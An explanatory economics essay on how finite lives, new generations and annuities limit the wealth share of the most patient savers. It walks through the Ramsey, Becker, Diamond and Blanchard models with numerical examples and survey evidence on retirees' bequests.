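# How finite lives and new generations limit the wealth of patient savers

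## Why the most patient own everything when nobody dies

People who save more end up richer, and economists explain part of the difference in saving by patience, the weight a person gives to the future compared with the present. In the standard model of economic growth, if everyone lived forever and differed only in patience, the most patient people would eventually own all the capital, even if they were only slightly more patient than the rest.

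Real economies are unequal, but the most patient savers don't own everything. This is probably partly because savers die, while young people keep arriving with wages to earn and no wealth. Economists study both facts with overlapping-generations models, in which people live for a limited time and new cohorts arrive while older ones are alive. How much death and new arrivals limit a patient saver's wealth depends a good deal on what heirs do with a fortune, and also on whether some owners never die. Trusts and endowments can last forever, and an AI system that held property might too. The world without death is the benchmark for judging these effects.

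### Patience and the return on capital

Capital means the things people own that help to produce income, such as machines, buildings and software, along with the shares and bonds that give a claim on them. Its yearly return is the interest rate, r. In growth models, r falls as the total amount of capital in the economy grows, because each machine added to a workshop raises output by less than the one before. Wages rise, because each worker has more equipment.

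The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which someone marks down future well-being. A lower rate means more patience. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928), the source of most of this theory, used about ¾ per cent as an illustration. At that rate, well-being a century away counts about half as much as well-being now, and at 3 per cent it counts about a twentieth as much.

Ramsey carefully distinguished this rate from r. Anyone who can lend or borrow at 5 per cent, however patient, will treat £100 today and £105 next year as equivalent, because a loan can turn one into the other. Patience affects how people spread their spending over the years.

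Most of the results below concern the steady state, in which the interest rate, each group's share of wealth and total capital (relative to the size of the economy, if it grows) no longer change.

### How fast consumption grows

Suppose a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount. An extra pound then matters half as much to someone who already spends twice as much. Now let this person put off one pound of spending for a year. Next year there will be 1 + r pounds to spend, but the well-being they bring counts for less, by a factor of 1 + ρ. Someone who has planned well gains nothing by shifting one more pound in either direction. This condition fixes the plan: next year's consumption divided by this year's must equal (1 + r)/(1 + ρ). For small rates that comes to

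growth rate of consumption = r − ρ.

With an interest rate of 5 per cent, a person whose discount rate is 2 per cent lets spending rise by about 3 per cent a year. A person with a discount rate of 5 per cent keeps spending level. A person with a discount rate of 7 per cent spends heavily at first and then cuts spending by about 2 per cent a year.

Economists call this the Keynes–Ramsey rule. The online text *Neoclassical Growth* gives the more general version, ρ + σ × (growth of consumption) = r, where σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the person. The logarithmic case is σ = 1. A higher σ slows consumption growth, so at σ = 2 the same gap between r and ρ produces half as much growth as in the logarithmic case.

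The rule determines how fast consumption grows but not where it starts. With logarithmic utility, a person spends a fixed fraction of total wealth each year, roughly equal to ρ. Total wealth is financial wealth (assets minus debts) plus human wealth (the present value of future wages). The patient person has a lower ρ, so they start by spending less out of the same resources, and what they don't spend earns r.

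### Sixty years and six hundred

Suppose two people consume the same amount today, but one discounts the future at 2 per cent a year and the other at 5 per cent. Both face the same interest rate, so it doesn't affect the comparison, even if it changes over the years. The patient person's consumption rises relative to the other's by 3 per cent a year. After 60 years, roughly an adult life, it has risen by a factor of about 6, and after 600 years by a factor of about 66 million. The impatient person's share can shrink that far only if they borrow against nearly all their future wages. If lenders refuse such loans, that person ends up with no capital but still spends each year's wages.

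Assuming equal consumption at the start slightly overstates the patient saver's advantage. If the two begin with equal total wealth instead, the patient one at first spends only two fifths as much as the other and needs about 30 years to catch up. If σ is 2 rather than 1, the factors shrink to about 2.5 after 60 years and 8,000 after 600. Even so, a three-point gap in discount rates still produces only the sort of inequality found between neighbours over a single lifetime, and it takes many lifetimes of unbroken compounding to produce anything like total ownership.

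A gap of that size may not be unusual. *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2018) points to many field and laboratory studies in which people's discount rates differ widely.

### Ramsey's conjecture

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, was 25 when the paper came out. The paper was mainly about how much of its income a nation should save, and in answering that, Ramsey refused to discount the future, a practice he called "ethically indefensible". But in the later parts he let people discount, to see how they would behave and what interest rate would result.

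Ramsey began with a community in which everyone has the same discount rate, ρ. As long as the interest rate, r, is above ρ, people want their consumption to rise over time, so they save. Capital then accumulates and r falls. The economy reaches a steady state when r equals ρ and saving stops. Ramsey warned that "it may be centuries" before this happens, since nobody can save a great deal in a short time. Until then, the existing stock of capital determines r, which may be far above ρ.

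Ramsey then let discount rates differ between families that live forever. A single interest rate cannot equal several different discount rates, so Ramsey put a ceiling and a floor on consumption. The ceiling is an income that gives a family all the well-being it could possibly have, a condition Ramsey called bliss. The floor is bare subsistence. Families whose discount rate ρ is below the interest rate r keep raising their consumption until they hit the ceiling. Families with ρ above r keep cutting theirs, running down their capital and then going into debt, until they hit the floor. Everyone's consumption is steady only once these families have reached their limits.

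The interest rate, r, must be at a level where the families' incomes add up to what the economy produces. Imagine 100 families, a bliss income of 10 and a subsistence income of 1. If the economy produces 280, it can support 20 families at bliss and 80 at subsistence, so r must be at a level where exactly 20 families have discount rates below it. Ramsey argued that there is in general one such solution. He ended the paper by describing the outcome as a society of two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Attanasio (2015), in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, remarks that this closing passage has received little attention compared with the rest of the paper.

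Later economists usually state the conjecture in a stronger form than Ramsey did. Ramsey's thrifty class includes every family whose discount rate ρ is below r, which could be a sizeable part of the population. In the stronger version, only the families with the lowest discount rate end up with capital. The two versions differ because Ramsey's has a ceiling, bliss. A family that reaches it has no reason to accumulate more, so r can stay above that family's discount rate permanently. Without the ceiling, every family with ρ below r keeps accumulating.

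### How the interest rate squeezes everyone else out

Suppose there are three families, with discount rates of 2, 3.5 and 5 per cent, and an interest rate, r, that starts at 6 per cent. At first all three plan for rising consumption. Capital grows and r falls. Once r drops below 5 per cent, the least patient family's consumption starts to shrink, and in the long run that family has no capital left. The same happens to the middle family once r drops below 3.5 per cent. The most patient family goes on saving until r reaches 2 per cent, its own discount rate. If r fell any lower, that family too would eat into its capital, and the resulting scarcity would push r back up.

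The middle family does not keep even a little of its capital. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, £100 kept as capital becomes £102 next year. To a family with a discount rate of 3.5 per cent and level consumption, that £102 is worth about £98.50 today, so it prefers to spend the £100 now. The same calculation applies every year until no capital is left.

The final fall in r may require less capital than one would expect. Suppose owners of capital receive a third of output and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. In the textbook version of the model, lowering r from 5 per cent to 2 per cent then takes about 70 per cent more capital per worker, which raises wages by about a fifth. People who end up owning nothing therefore earn higher wages because of the capital others own.

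In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved that in the model's steady state the interest rate equals the lowest discount rate in the population, the households with that rate own the entire capital stock, and everyone else lives on wages. Economists have since proved a stronger result for continuous-time models, that from some finite date onwards only the most patient household holds any capital.

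*Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) stresses that the outcome does not depend on who earns more or who owned what at the start. A patient person who starts poor eventually becomes richer than an impatient heir. The most patient don't win by investing better, since everyone gets the same rate of return r.

Drugeon and Wigniolle studied a case simple enough to follow each person's wealth year by year. Their people have logarithmic utility, and some also have present bias, an extra preference for today over every later date. Each year a person's total wealth grows by the common return and shrinks by the fraction the person spends, so whoever spends the smallest fraction ends up with all the wealth. Patience matters because it lowers that fraction, but the person with the lowest discount rate may not spend the least. By their formula, somebody who discounts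 the future by 3 per cent a year, and also takes 30 per cent off everything later than today, spends about 4.2 per cent of total wealth each year. Somebody who discounts by 4 per cent without present bias spends 4 per cent, and so ends up with everything.

### Two doubts about the theorem

The proof is sound, but Becker's households have two features that real savers may lack. One is a constant discount rate. Hayashi surveys models in which the rate varies. If people become less patient as they consume more, households that differ in patience can coexist in the long run, each at the level of consumption where its own ρ equals r. If people become more patient as they grow richer, which is closer to what studies of rich and poor households suggest, their wealth tends to diverge again. In Hayashi's own model, households can spend money on things that make them more patient, such as education.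 They split into a class that keeps investing in patience and grows richer, and a class that stops investing and eventually loses everything.

Becker's households also take the interest rate as given, which makes sense for a small saver but is an odd assumption for one who owns the whole capital stock. Pichler and Sorger (2006), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, call it a severe shortcoming, one that Sorger had pointed out in 2002. A household that owns most of the capital will notice that further saving lowers the return on everything it already has. So it has a reason to stop accumulating while r is still above its own discount rate, and that can leave r high enough for less patient households to keep some capital too. Sorger constructed examples with a steady state in which every household owns some capital. The theorem is therefore more credible when many households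 share the lowest discount rate than when only one has it.

### What domination can mean

When economists write that the most patient "dominate", the word can describe different situations. One person or institution might hold nearly all the capital. The holder might instead be a family line linked by bequests, with no one member in charge for long. Or it might be a class of people who share a low discount rate but may have nothing else in common.

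In a world without death, it is easy to confuse a person, a family and a whole class of equally patient households. The "household" in Becker's model lives forever, so it can stand for a person or a family, and if only one household has the lowest discount rate, it is also the whole of its class. If a thousand households share that rate, the class ends up owning everything, but the theorem does not imply that any one of them takes over the wealth of the other 999. Their consumption grows at the same pace, so the ratios between their consumption levels stay constant.

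Once people die, it matters whether the patient saver is a person, a family line or a class. Someone who saves for 60 years and then dies gets the factor of 6, not the 66 million. A family line can go on compounding, but only if the heirs keep the fortune together and are as patient as the founder was. Hayashi finds this reading the most morally troubling, since nobody chooses the family or the degree of patience they are born with. A class can keep its capital without any inheritance. Ramsey had already sketched a community in which everyone starts and ends working life with no capital, yet each group with a common discount rate holds a constant amount, because its younger members save while its older ones spend.

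Finite lives may therefore prevent any one person from owning everything while still allowing the most patient people as a class to do so, with the family line somewhere in between. Even without death, the arrival of new people may limit how much the most patient own. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy in which everyone lives forever but new people keep arriving with no wealth. They find that the most patient can still end up owning all the capital, but that the economy can also settle into a state in which others own some of it.

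## Saving for one lifetime

Most savers expect to stop working one day, and they save so that they can keep spending afterwards. Their savings only have to last until they die, so they don't need a fortune that keeps compounding for six hundred years.

Economists call this life-cycle saving. Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg worked out the theory in two essays between 1952 and 1954, and Modigliani described its simplest version in his 1985 Nobel lecture, *Life Cycle, Individual Thrift and the Wealth of Nations*. In that version, a person earns the same income every year until retirement and nothing afterwards, and savings earn no interest. The person spends the same amount every year of adult life and leaves no inheritance.

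Someone who earns £50,000 a year for 40 years, and then lives for 10 more, can spend £40,000 a year throughout. They save £10,000 a year while working, have £400,000 when they retire, and have spent all of it by the time they die.

The country stays wealthy even though each person's savings run out, because younger people save while older people spend. Over the 50 years, this person's wealth averages £200,000 and their income averages £40,000 a year. In a country of such people, with equal numbers at every age, total wealth is therefore five times yearly income. Modigliani and Brumberg found that in this simple case the ratio is always half the length of retirement in years. Five was close to early estimates for the United States, so saving for retirement could account for nearly all of that country's wealth without any inheritance.

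### Two periods and a wage

Patience doesn't affect saving in this version, because everyone spends the same amount every year. To include patience, economists use a model in which people choose how much to save, and their savings determine wages and the interest rate, r. The smallest such model has two ages, young and old. It grew out of a 1958 model by Paul Samuelson. According to Weil's *Overlapping Generations* (2008), Samuelson started from the observation that "we live in a world where new generations are always coming along". Samuelson's economy had no durable goods, so people could provide for old age only through loans between age groups. Peter Diamond's *National Debt in a Neoclassical Growth Model* (1965) added production, so the young could lend their savings to firms, which used them as capital.

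Diamond's people work in the first period of life and are retired in the second. A young person earns a wage, w, and saves part of it, s. Write R for the return over the whole period, which may be 30 years or so. Then

consumption when young = w − s,

consumption when old = (1 + R) × s.

Nobody inherits anything and nobody leaves anything. Diamond noted that some of the paper's conclusions depend on this.

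Suppose again that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and let β be the weight a young person gives to well-being in old age. The more patient the person, the closer β is to 1. The person chooses s to make

log(w − s) + β × log((1 + R) × s)

as large as possible. Saving one more pound costs 1/(w − s) in well-being now and adds β/s later. The best plan makes the two equal, which gives

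s = β/(1 + β) × w.

So a young person saves a fixed fraction of the wage, and that fraction depends only on patience, not on the return R. Vähämaa (2019), in *Advanced Macroeconomics 1*, explains that two effects cancel under logarithmic utility. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets a person save less and still be comfortable in old age.

Next period's capital is the total savings of this period's young. Reed College's *The Diamond Model* describes the old gradually selling their capital to the young, who pay for it out of their earnings. Everyone who owns capital in this economy has therefore bought it with the wages of a single working life.

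### A patient half and an impatient half

Suppose each period lasts 30 years, everyone earns the same wage, and half of every generation discounts the future at 1 per cent a year while the other half discounts it at 4 per cent. With continuous compounding, β is 0.74 for the patient and 0.30 for the impatient, so the patient save about 43 per cent of their wages and the impatient about 23 per cent. The patient half of the population then owns about 65 per cent of the capital.

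The patient in the next generation also start with only a wage and save 43 per cent of it. Wages and the interest rate may have changed, but each group still saves the same fraction of its wage as before, so the patient own 65 per cent of the capital in every generation.

Compounding still favours patient people within each life. They start out consuming about three quarters as much as impatient people and consume 1.84 times as much in old age, so their relative consumption rises by a factor of about 2.5. In Diamond's economy it rises no further, because the next generation of patient people doesn't start with what the last one accumulated.

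The interest rate, r, also settles higher in Diamond's economy than in Becker's. If owners of capital receive a third of output, the population is constant and capital doesn't wear out, r settles at about 3.1 per cent a year in Diamond's economy and 1 per cent in Becker's, where the impatient end up with no capital. Diamond's impatient people keep saving because they will have no wage when they are old. Even if everyone were patient and discounted at 1 per cent, r in Diamond's economy would settle at about 2.6 per cent, because each person stops accumulating after one working life.

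Patient and impatient countries can coexist in the same way. Buiter (1979), in *Time Preference and International Lending and Borrowing in an Overlapping-Generations Model*, joined two economies of Diamond's type that differed only in patience. If they are growing, the more patient country runs a permanent surplus with the other, but in the steady state its share of their combined wealth stays constant.

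The figure of 65 per cent depends on the numbers chosen, and some changes make a large difference:

- If only one person in a hundred is patient, that person owns about 1.8 per cent of the capital.
- If the patient half don't discount the future at all, they save half their wages and own 68 per cent. In this example, no greater degree of patience is possible without preferring the future to the present.
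- If the impatient half save almost nothing for old age, the patient half own almost everything, even though nobody inherits.
- If the patient earn half as much as the impatient, they own only about 48 per cent.

In the last case, a patient person who starts poor doesn't live long enough to overtake everyone else, as they eventually would in a world without death.

Patient savers' share is exactly constant only with logarithmic utility. If extra consumption loses its value faster (σ = 2), saving depends on the interest rate, and their share can change while the economy adjusts. In the steady state it is about 58 per cent.

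### Longer retirement, unspent money and lower wages

Patient people in the example can save as much as they like, but their share of wealth stays constant because every cohort starts with only its wages. How much this result depends on the example's other assumptions should also be checked.

People now spend longer in retirement than they did when Modigliani and Brumberg were writing. In the United States, life expectancy at 65 rose from 13.9 years in 1950 to 19.6 in 2019, as French, Jones and McGee report in *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?* (2023). Suppose people work for 40 years and have the same two discount rates as before. If retirement lasts 10 years, the patient save about 16 per cent of their lifetime earnings, in present value, and the impatient about 8 per cent. If it lasts 20 years, they save 27 and 12 per cent. With the longer retirement, everyone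 saves more and the economy has more capital, but the patient's share of their cohort's wealth at retirement rises only from 68 to 69 per cent.

Money left unspent at death matters more, and its effect depends on who gets it. Suppose that everyone dies with half of their retirement wealth unspent, perhaps because they die sooner than expected. If the government collected this money and divided it equally among the young, each would start with a wage plus the same gift, and the patient would still own 65 per cent. If the money goes instead to children who are as patient as their parents and treat it like any other income, the children of the patient start ahead. The patient's share then rises over the generations but levels off at about 71 per cent, because each generation spends most of what it receives. If people leave a fifth of their retirement wealth unspent, the share levels off at 67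 per cent. It could rise much higher if parents deliberately saved for their heirs.

When the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to wages, falls, the young can buy less capital relative to output because they buy it out of their wages. In Diamond's logarithmic example, this raises the long-run interest rate, r. With the numbers used here, halving the labour share from two thirds to one third halves capital relative to output and raises r from about 3.1 to about 6.5 per cent a year. The patient still own 65 per cent, because everyone's wages shrink in the same proportion. But the higher return would matter a great deal to an owner who never retired and didn't depend on wages.

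Of these three changes, only unspent money lets an advantage pass from one generation to the next, so it matters whether old people spend what they have saved.

### Do the old spend their wealth?

In the simplest life-cycle theory, people start to run down their wealth as soon as they retire and have none left when they die. Many retirees don't do this. Modigliani already accepted in 1985 that old people's wealth falls more slowly than this theory implies.

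Much of the newer evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey that interviews the same people every two years until they die, then asks their survivors what they left behind. French and colleagues took households aged 71 to 76 in 1996, divided them into thirds by lifetime income, and followed them until 2014. They measured wealth as houses, savings, shares and businesses, minus debts. They left out Social Security and traditional pensions, which pay an income for life but have no value after death.

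The median single person in the top third had about $200,000 at the start (in 2014 dollars), and this group still had substantial wealth well into their nineties. The middle third ran down some of their wealth, and the bottom third had almost none to begin with. Couples were richer in every group, and those in the top third also kept large amounts into their nineties.

Couples may not draw on their wealth at all while both spouses are alive. In a sample of 4,634 retired households from the same survey, De Nardi, French and colleagues found in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (2021) that the median wealth of surviving couples in the top third kept rising until they were almost 90. But when one spouse died, the household's wealth fell by $160,000 on average. Medical bills at the end of life explain part of the fall, but most of the money went to children and other heirs.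 The surviving spouse then drew down the rest somewhat faster than the couple had, and by the second death much of the couple's wealth was gone.

These figures probably make the old look thriftier than they are. Richer people live longer, so the survivors of a cohort are richer on average than its original members, even if every survivor is spending down their savings. Sorting people by income reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Modigliani pointed out another bias, which arises because old people who run out of money tend to move in with younger relatives, and surveys then stop counting them as separate households. Including pensions also brings savings closer to the life-cycle pattern, because a pension's value falls every year as its holder's remaining life gets shorter. But nobody can inherit a pension, so it makes sense to leave pensions out when measuring what one generation can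 pass to the next. French and colleagues conclude that the puzzle remains however researchers correct for survival.

Bequests are very unequal. In the same survey, about 41 per cent of households left nothing when their last member died. The rest left $335,000 on average, and the top 5 per cent of all households left more than $1 million. About 80 per cent of the money went to children. So the assumption that people use up their savings is roughly right for a large part of the population, and it fails mostly among people with a lot to leave. Even the top third in this survey are mostly comfortable retirees, so the data don't show much about the very largest fortunes.

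### Why they hold on to it

One explanation is caution, because nobody knows how long they will live. A retiree who plans to use up their savings by 85 will have none left if they live to 95. Richer people also tend to live longer. According to research that French and colleagues cite, a 70-year-old man in poor health, in the bottom fifth by income, can expect to live about 6 more years, while a healthy woman of the same age in the top fifth can expect about 16. Care also gets more expensive with age. For single people in the middle third, average medical costs rose from about $6,000 a year at 76 to $26,000 at 100. Those figures include payments by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with little money, but richer people have to pay such bills themselves.

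Others may want to leave money to their heirs. This could explain why the rich hold on to more, since they can afford to give and often have children who earn less than they did. Many people also don't want to sell their homes. Housing makes up 46 per cent of the average retiree's wealth in the survey. A reverse mortgage lets an owner borrow against a house and repay the loan when it is sold, but in 2011 only about 2 per cent of homeowners aged 65 or over had one.

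These motives are hard to tell apart from savings alone, because the same money can serve all of them. Someone who keeps $300,000 for a nursing home they never need will leave $300,000 to their children. French and colleagues report that models with and without a desire to leave bequests fit the data on retirees' wealth about equally well, so researchers look for other evidence. People could protect themselves against outliving their savings by buying an annuity, which pays an income for life but leaves nothing to heirs. Few do, and some economists take this as a sign that people want to leave bequests. But retirees with children don't seem to run down their wealth more slowly than those without.

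De Nardi and colleagues used a model of retirement, fitted to savings, bequests and Medicaid use, to estimate how much medical costs and the desire to leave bequests add to retirees' wealth. Average wealth would be 3.1 per cent lower without medical costs, 14.8 per cent lower without the desire to leave bequests, and 42.5 per cent lower without both. The combined effect is far larger than the sum of the two because either motive alone is enough to make people keep much of the money. They also found that 53 per cent of households save more for medical costs than for bequests, but richer households and couples, who own most of the wealth, save more for bequests.

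*Why Do Households Save and Work?* (2025), by Borella, De Nardi and colleagues, extends this kind of model to the whole of adult life, using data on Americans born between 1941 and 1945. It estimates that total wealth would be 56.9 per cent lower if people saved only for retirement, without knowing how long it would last. The motive that Modigliani and Brumberg started from would therefore account for somewhat less than half of what households own. Removing the desire to leave bequests would lower wealth by 23.8 per cent, again a larger effect than removing medical costs, which would lower it by 13.1 per cent.

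These estimates depend on how well the models capture preferences that nobody can observe directly, and French and colleagues think the relative importance of the motives is still unresolved. But De Nardi and colleagues estimate that only 44 per cent of what retirees leave is a deliberate bequest, and that the rest is money they had kept for themselves and did not live to spend.

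## A constant risk of death: the perpetual-youth model

Much of the money that old people leave behind was kept in case they lived longer. Insurance could in principle remove the need to hold this extra money. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) worked out how someone with an uncertain lifespan should save if insurers offered fairly priced contracts. In *Debt, Deficits, and Finite Horizons*, Blanchard (1985) modeled a whole economy of such people.

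People in this model face the same risk of dying every year, however old they are, so economists call it the perpetual-youth model. Johns Hopkins University's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* gives the example of someone who has already lived a thousand years and has the same chance of surviving the coming year as a newborn. This is untrue of real people, but it simplifies the maths. It also gives patient savers more time to build wealth than Diamond's model, in which everyone retires after one working life. Some of Blanchard's savers live for centuries while their wealth compounds, so the model shows whether random deaths alone can stop patient savers from taking over the economy's wealth.

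### Yaari's annuities

Let p be the death rate, the yearly probability of dying. Expected remaining life is 1/p at every age, so if p is 2 per cent, it is 50 years.

In a group of 1,000 people with £100,000 each and an annual risk of death, p, of 2 per cent, about 20 will die over the next year and leave £2 million in total. An insurer can promise every customer £2,000 a year for life in return for the customer's £100,000 at death. Its payments and receipts balance, so competing insurers will end up offering about these terms. The contract is an annuity, and a saver who holds one earns r + p, where r is the ordinary interest rate. If r is 2 per cent, the saver earns 4 per cent.

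Yaari showed that people who don't care about leaving an inheritance should put all their wealth into annuities of this kind. Money they own when they die is worth nothing to them, and the insurer will pay them now for the right to it. According to *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, Yaari was a doctoral student at Stanford when he introduced annuities into life-cycle theory with this work.

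Borrowers face the reverse contract. A lender who might lose the money when the borrower dies charges r + p, where the extra p is in effect a premium for life insurance that pays off the debt.

The risk of death also makes people care less about the future. With a death rate of p, the chance of being alive in t years is e^(−pt). With a discount rate of ρ, well-being t years from now counts for e^(−ρt) if the person lives to enjoy it. Its expected weight is the product of the two, e^(−(ρ + p)t). A person with a discount rate of 1 per cent and a death rate of 2 per cent therefore plans like someone who lives forever and has a discount rate of 3 per cent.

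But this person also earns r + p, so the death rate drops out of the rule for consumption growth:

(r + p) − (ρ + p) = r − ρ.

This is the Keynes–Ramsey rule again, so while they are alive, annuity holders raise their consumption as fast as people who never die. Without annuities, the patient person in the example would earn 2 per cent, discount at 3 per cent and let consumption fall by 1 per cent a year. With a steady wage, they would have no reason to save. Since few people buy annuities, the model's assumption that people hold them favours patient savers.

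### What people spend

Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and call this year's consumption c. It grows at r − ρ, and the person discounts future amounts at r + p, the return on annuities. The present value of lifetime consumption is then c divided by the difference between these two rates, which is ρ + p. It has to equal financial wealth, w, plus human wealth, h, so

c = (ρ + p) × (w + h).

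With a constant wage of y a year for life, human wealth is h = y/(r + p). If r and p are both 2 per cent, human wealth is 25 years' pay.

Blanchard was mainly interested in government debt, and assumed a constant death rate to make total spending easier to calculate. Old people normally spend a larger fraction of their wealth than young people do, because they have fewer years left, so calculating total spending requires knowing how much people of each age own. If everyone has the same expected remaining life, equally patient people all spend the same fraction, and it is enough to know their total wealth.

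A survivor's wealth earns r + p, but the wealth of the whole population earns only r because, as Blanchard explains, the annuities transfer the extra p from people who die to survivors.

### Blanchard's bound

If the discount rate is 1 per cent, the death rate 2 per cent and the interest rate 4 per cent, each survivor's consumption grows by 3 per cent a year. Among people who arrive in the same year, the number of survivors falls by 2 per cent a year, so the group's total consumption grows by about 1 per cent a year forever, even when almost all its members are dead. The same is true of later arrivals, so the economy's total consumption would have to rise without end, which is impossible with a constant population and no technical progress.

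The general condition is that survivors' consumption must grow more slowly than death removes them. That means r − ρ < p, or

r < ρ + p.

Blanchard derived the condition for a small country that borrows and lends at a fixed world interest rate. He also showed that a closed economy satisfies it automatically, because saving adds to capital and lowers r. In a growing population, the birth rate replaces p. The ceiling on r is higher if extra consumption loses its value faster than in the logarithmic case. At σ = 2 it is ρ + 2p, because consumption grows half as fast.

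If wages are constant through life and everyone is equally patient, the interest rate r must also be above the discount rate ρ. People start with no financial wealth, so they can own capital only if they save early and spend more later, and they will do that only if r exceeds ρ. With a discount rate of 1 per cent and a death rate of 2 per cent, r must lie between 1 and 3 per cent. Without death it would be exactly 1 per cent, and shorter lives mean less capital and a higher r.

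### Patient lenders and impatient borrowers

Now let people differ in patience. Everyone earns the same wage, faces the same death rate and starts with nothing but human wealth, h. A survivor's total wealth grows at r − ρ, so after t years it is h × e^((r − ρ)t). In a constant population, the share of people who arrived t years ago is proportional to e^(−pt). Averaging over all ages gives average total wealth of h × p/(p + ρ − r) for people with discount rate ρ. Subtracting h leaves their average financial wealth:

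h × (r − ρ)/(p + ρ − r).

On average, people with ρ below r own assets and people with ρ above r are in debt. As r approaches the ceiling ρ + p, the denominator shrinks towards zero and average wealth grows without limit.

Suppose half the population has a discount rate of 1 per cent and the other half 4 per cent, and p and r are both 2 per cent. Human wealth is then 25 years' pay. The fraction in the formula is 1/1 for the patient, so on average they hold 25 years' pay each. It is −2/4 for the impatient, so on average they owe 12.5 years' pay each. The average across the whole population is 6.25 years' pay, which is the economy's capital per person. An interest rate of 2 per cent is consistent with that amount of capital if, for example, the owners of capital receive a third of output and 6 per cent of capital wears out each year.

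The patient half of the population therefore holds wealth worth twice the capital stock, half of it in capital and half in loans to the impatient.

A patient newcomer starts by spending 75 per cent of their pay and saving the rest, and after 29 years is spending more than their pay. An impatient newcomer starts by spending one and a half times their pay. After about 20 years they are spending less than their pay and using the difference to service debt. The patient person's consumption overtakes the impatient person's after 23 years.

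When a patient saver dies, the insurer takes all their wealth, and the newcomer who replaces them has only a wage. Patient savers as a group still keep their wealth, because the insurer uses what those who die leave behind to pay those who are still alive.

These figures depend heavily on loans against future wages. Without such loans, the impatient would spend their pay each year and own nothing. With the same technology, r would settle at about 1.6 per cent, and the patient would each hold about 13 years' pay. Together they would own exactly all the capital, as in Becker's world without death. In the Diamond economy of the previous section, the patient half owned only 65 per cent because the impatient had to save for retirement, a reason to save that is absent under perpetual youth.

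Farmer (2018), in *Pricing Assets in a Perpetual Youth Model*, used two such types to study why asset prices swing so much. Expected life was again 50 years, and the two halves of the population discounted the future at about 2.4 and 5.7 per cent a year. The gap between the two rates determines how much people lend to each other and allows part of the population to be net debtors. In the version with logarithmic utility, the real interest rate was 3.2 per cent. The economy has no capital, only private loans and a modest government debt. Farmer's patient people would each hold roughly 11 years' income by the two-type formula, nearly all of it in loans to the impatient.

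### Making lives longer

The old result returns as death becomes rare, as it should if the perpetual-youth model treats death correctly. At least one group must own assets for the economy to have any capital, so r must be above the lowest discount rate. It must also be below the lowest discount rate plus p. As p falls towards zero, these two limits converge, so r approaches the discount rate of the most patient group.

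The figures below are for the same two groups and the same technology, with the interest rate recalculated for each death rate. Wealth and debt are averages per person, in years of pay.

| Death rate | Expected remaining life | Interest rate | Patient: wealth | Impatient: debt | Impatient: spending as share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 3.0% | 14 | 3 | 91% |
| 2% | 50 years | 2.0% | 25 | 12.5 | 75% |
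| 1% | 100 years | 1.5% | 42 | 28 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1.05% | 98 | 84 | 12% |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching infinity | 1.0% | 114 | 100 | 0% |

In the limit, impatient households owe 100 years' pay. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, that equals the present value of all their future wages, so everything they earn goes to their creditors. The impatient households in Becker's model can't borrow against future wages, so they lose all their capital but keep their pay.

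Patient people's wealth rises gradually as lives lengthen. Doubling expected life from 50 to 100 years raises their average wealth by about two thirds, and impatient people still spend more than half of what they earn. Longer lives also lower the interest rate, which partly offsets the extra time for compounding. This offset would not occur if only one patient person lived longer.

### The richest of the patient

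Within the patient class, wealth depends only on how long a person has been saving. Half of its members have saved for less than 35 years, and the median member has about 10 years' pay. The average is 25 years' pay because a few members have lived very long and become very rich.

For a patient person's total wealth to exceed x times its starting level, they must have lived for at least log(x)/(r − ρ) years. The chance of living that long is e^(−pt), with t set to this number of years, which works out as

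share of people above x = x^(−p/(r − ρ)).

This is a Pareto distribution, the pattern that Vilfredo Pareto found in the 1890s in records of income and wealth. Its exponent is p/(r − ρ), and a lower exponent means more very large fortunes. In the example the exponent is 2, so doubling x leaves a quarter as many people above it. One patient person in a hundred has at least ten times the wealth they started with, and one in ten thousand has at least a hundred times.

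The average of a Pareto distribution is finite only if the exponent is above 1. Here that means p must be greater than r − ρ, which is the same condition as Blanchard's bound. If r − ρ is greater than p, wealth grows with age faster than the number of survivors falls, so each older group holds more in total than the next younger one, and the sum over all ages grows without limit.

Long before Blanchard, Wold and Whittle's *A Model Explaining the Pareto Distribution of Wealth* (1957) showed that steady growth interrupted by random deaths produces this pattern. That paper took the growth of fortunes as given. Stachurski and Toda's *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2019) derived this growth from people's saving decisions, in an economy with annuities and several degrees of patience. The paper proved that such an economy always has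 a steady state and that its wealth distribution has a Pareto tail with an exponent above 1. If everyone is equally patient, the tail disappears, because nobody in the economy then has a reason to lend or borrow.

The theorem in the paper's title assumes that people live forever, have constant discount rates and earn a safe return. Under these assumptions, large fortunes can't be more unequal than incomes, however irregular the incomes are. The theorem compares equally patient people, so it doesn't contradict the result that the most patient end up with everything. In a steady state with uncertain incomes, r must be below everyone's discount rate, so anyone who becomes rich enough starts to spend the fortune down. Random death allows r to be above the patient group's discount rate, which lets some of its members become far richer than the others.

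*Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (2020) combines random death with unequal wages and finds that the wealth tail takes the lower of two exponents, one from compounding and one from wages. Compounding determines the largest fortunes only if the return on wealth is high enough.

Patience may also change during a person's life. *Wealth Distribution with Random Discount Factors* (Toda 2017) models people who switch at random between more and less patient states. If nobody died, the spread of wealth would widen forever, but random death again produces a Pareto tail. The tail's exponent depends heavily on how long each spell of patience lasts, because a saver has to stay patient for a long time to get far ahead. In Toda's numerical example, raising the persistence of patience from 0.9 to 0.995 lowers the exponent from 31, which means almost no large fortunes, to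 1.5.

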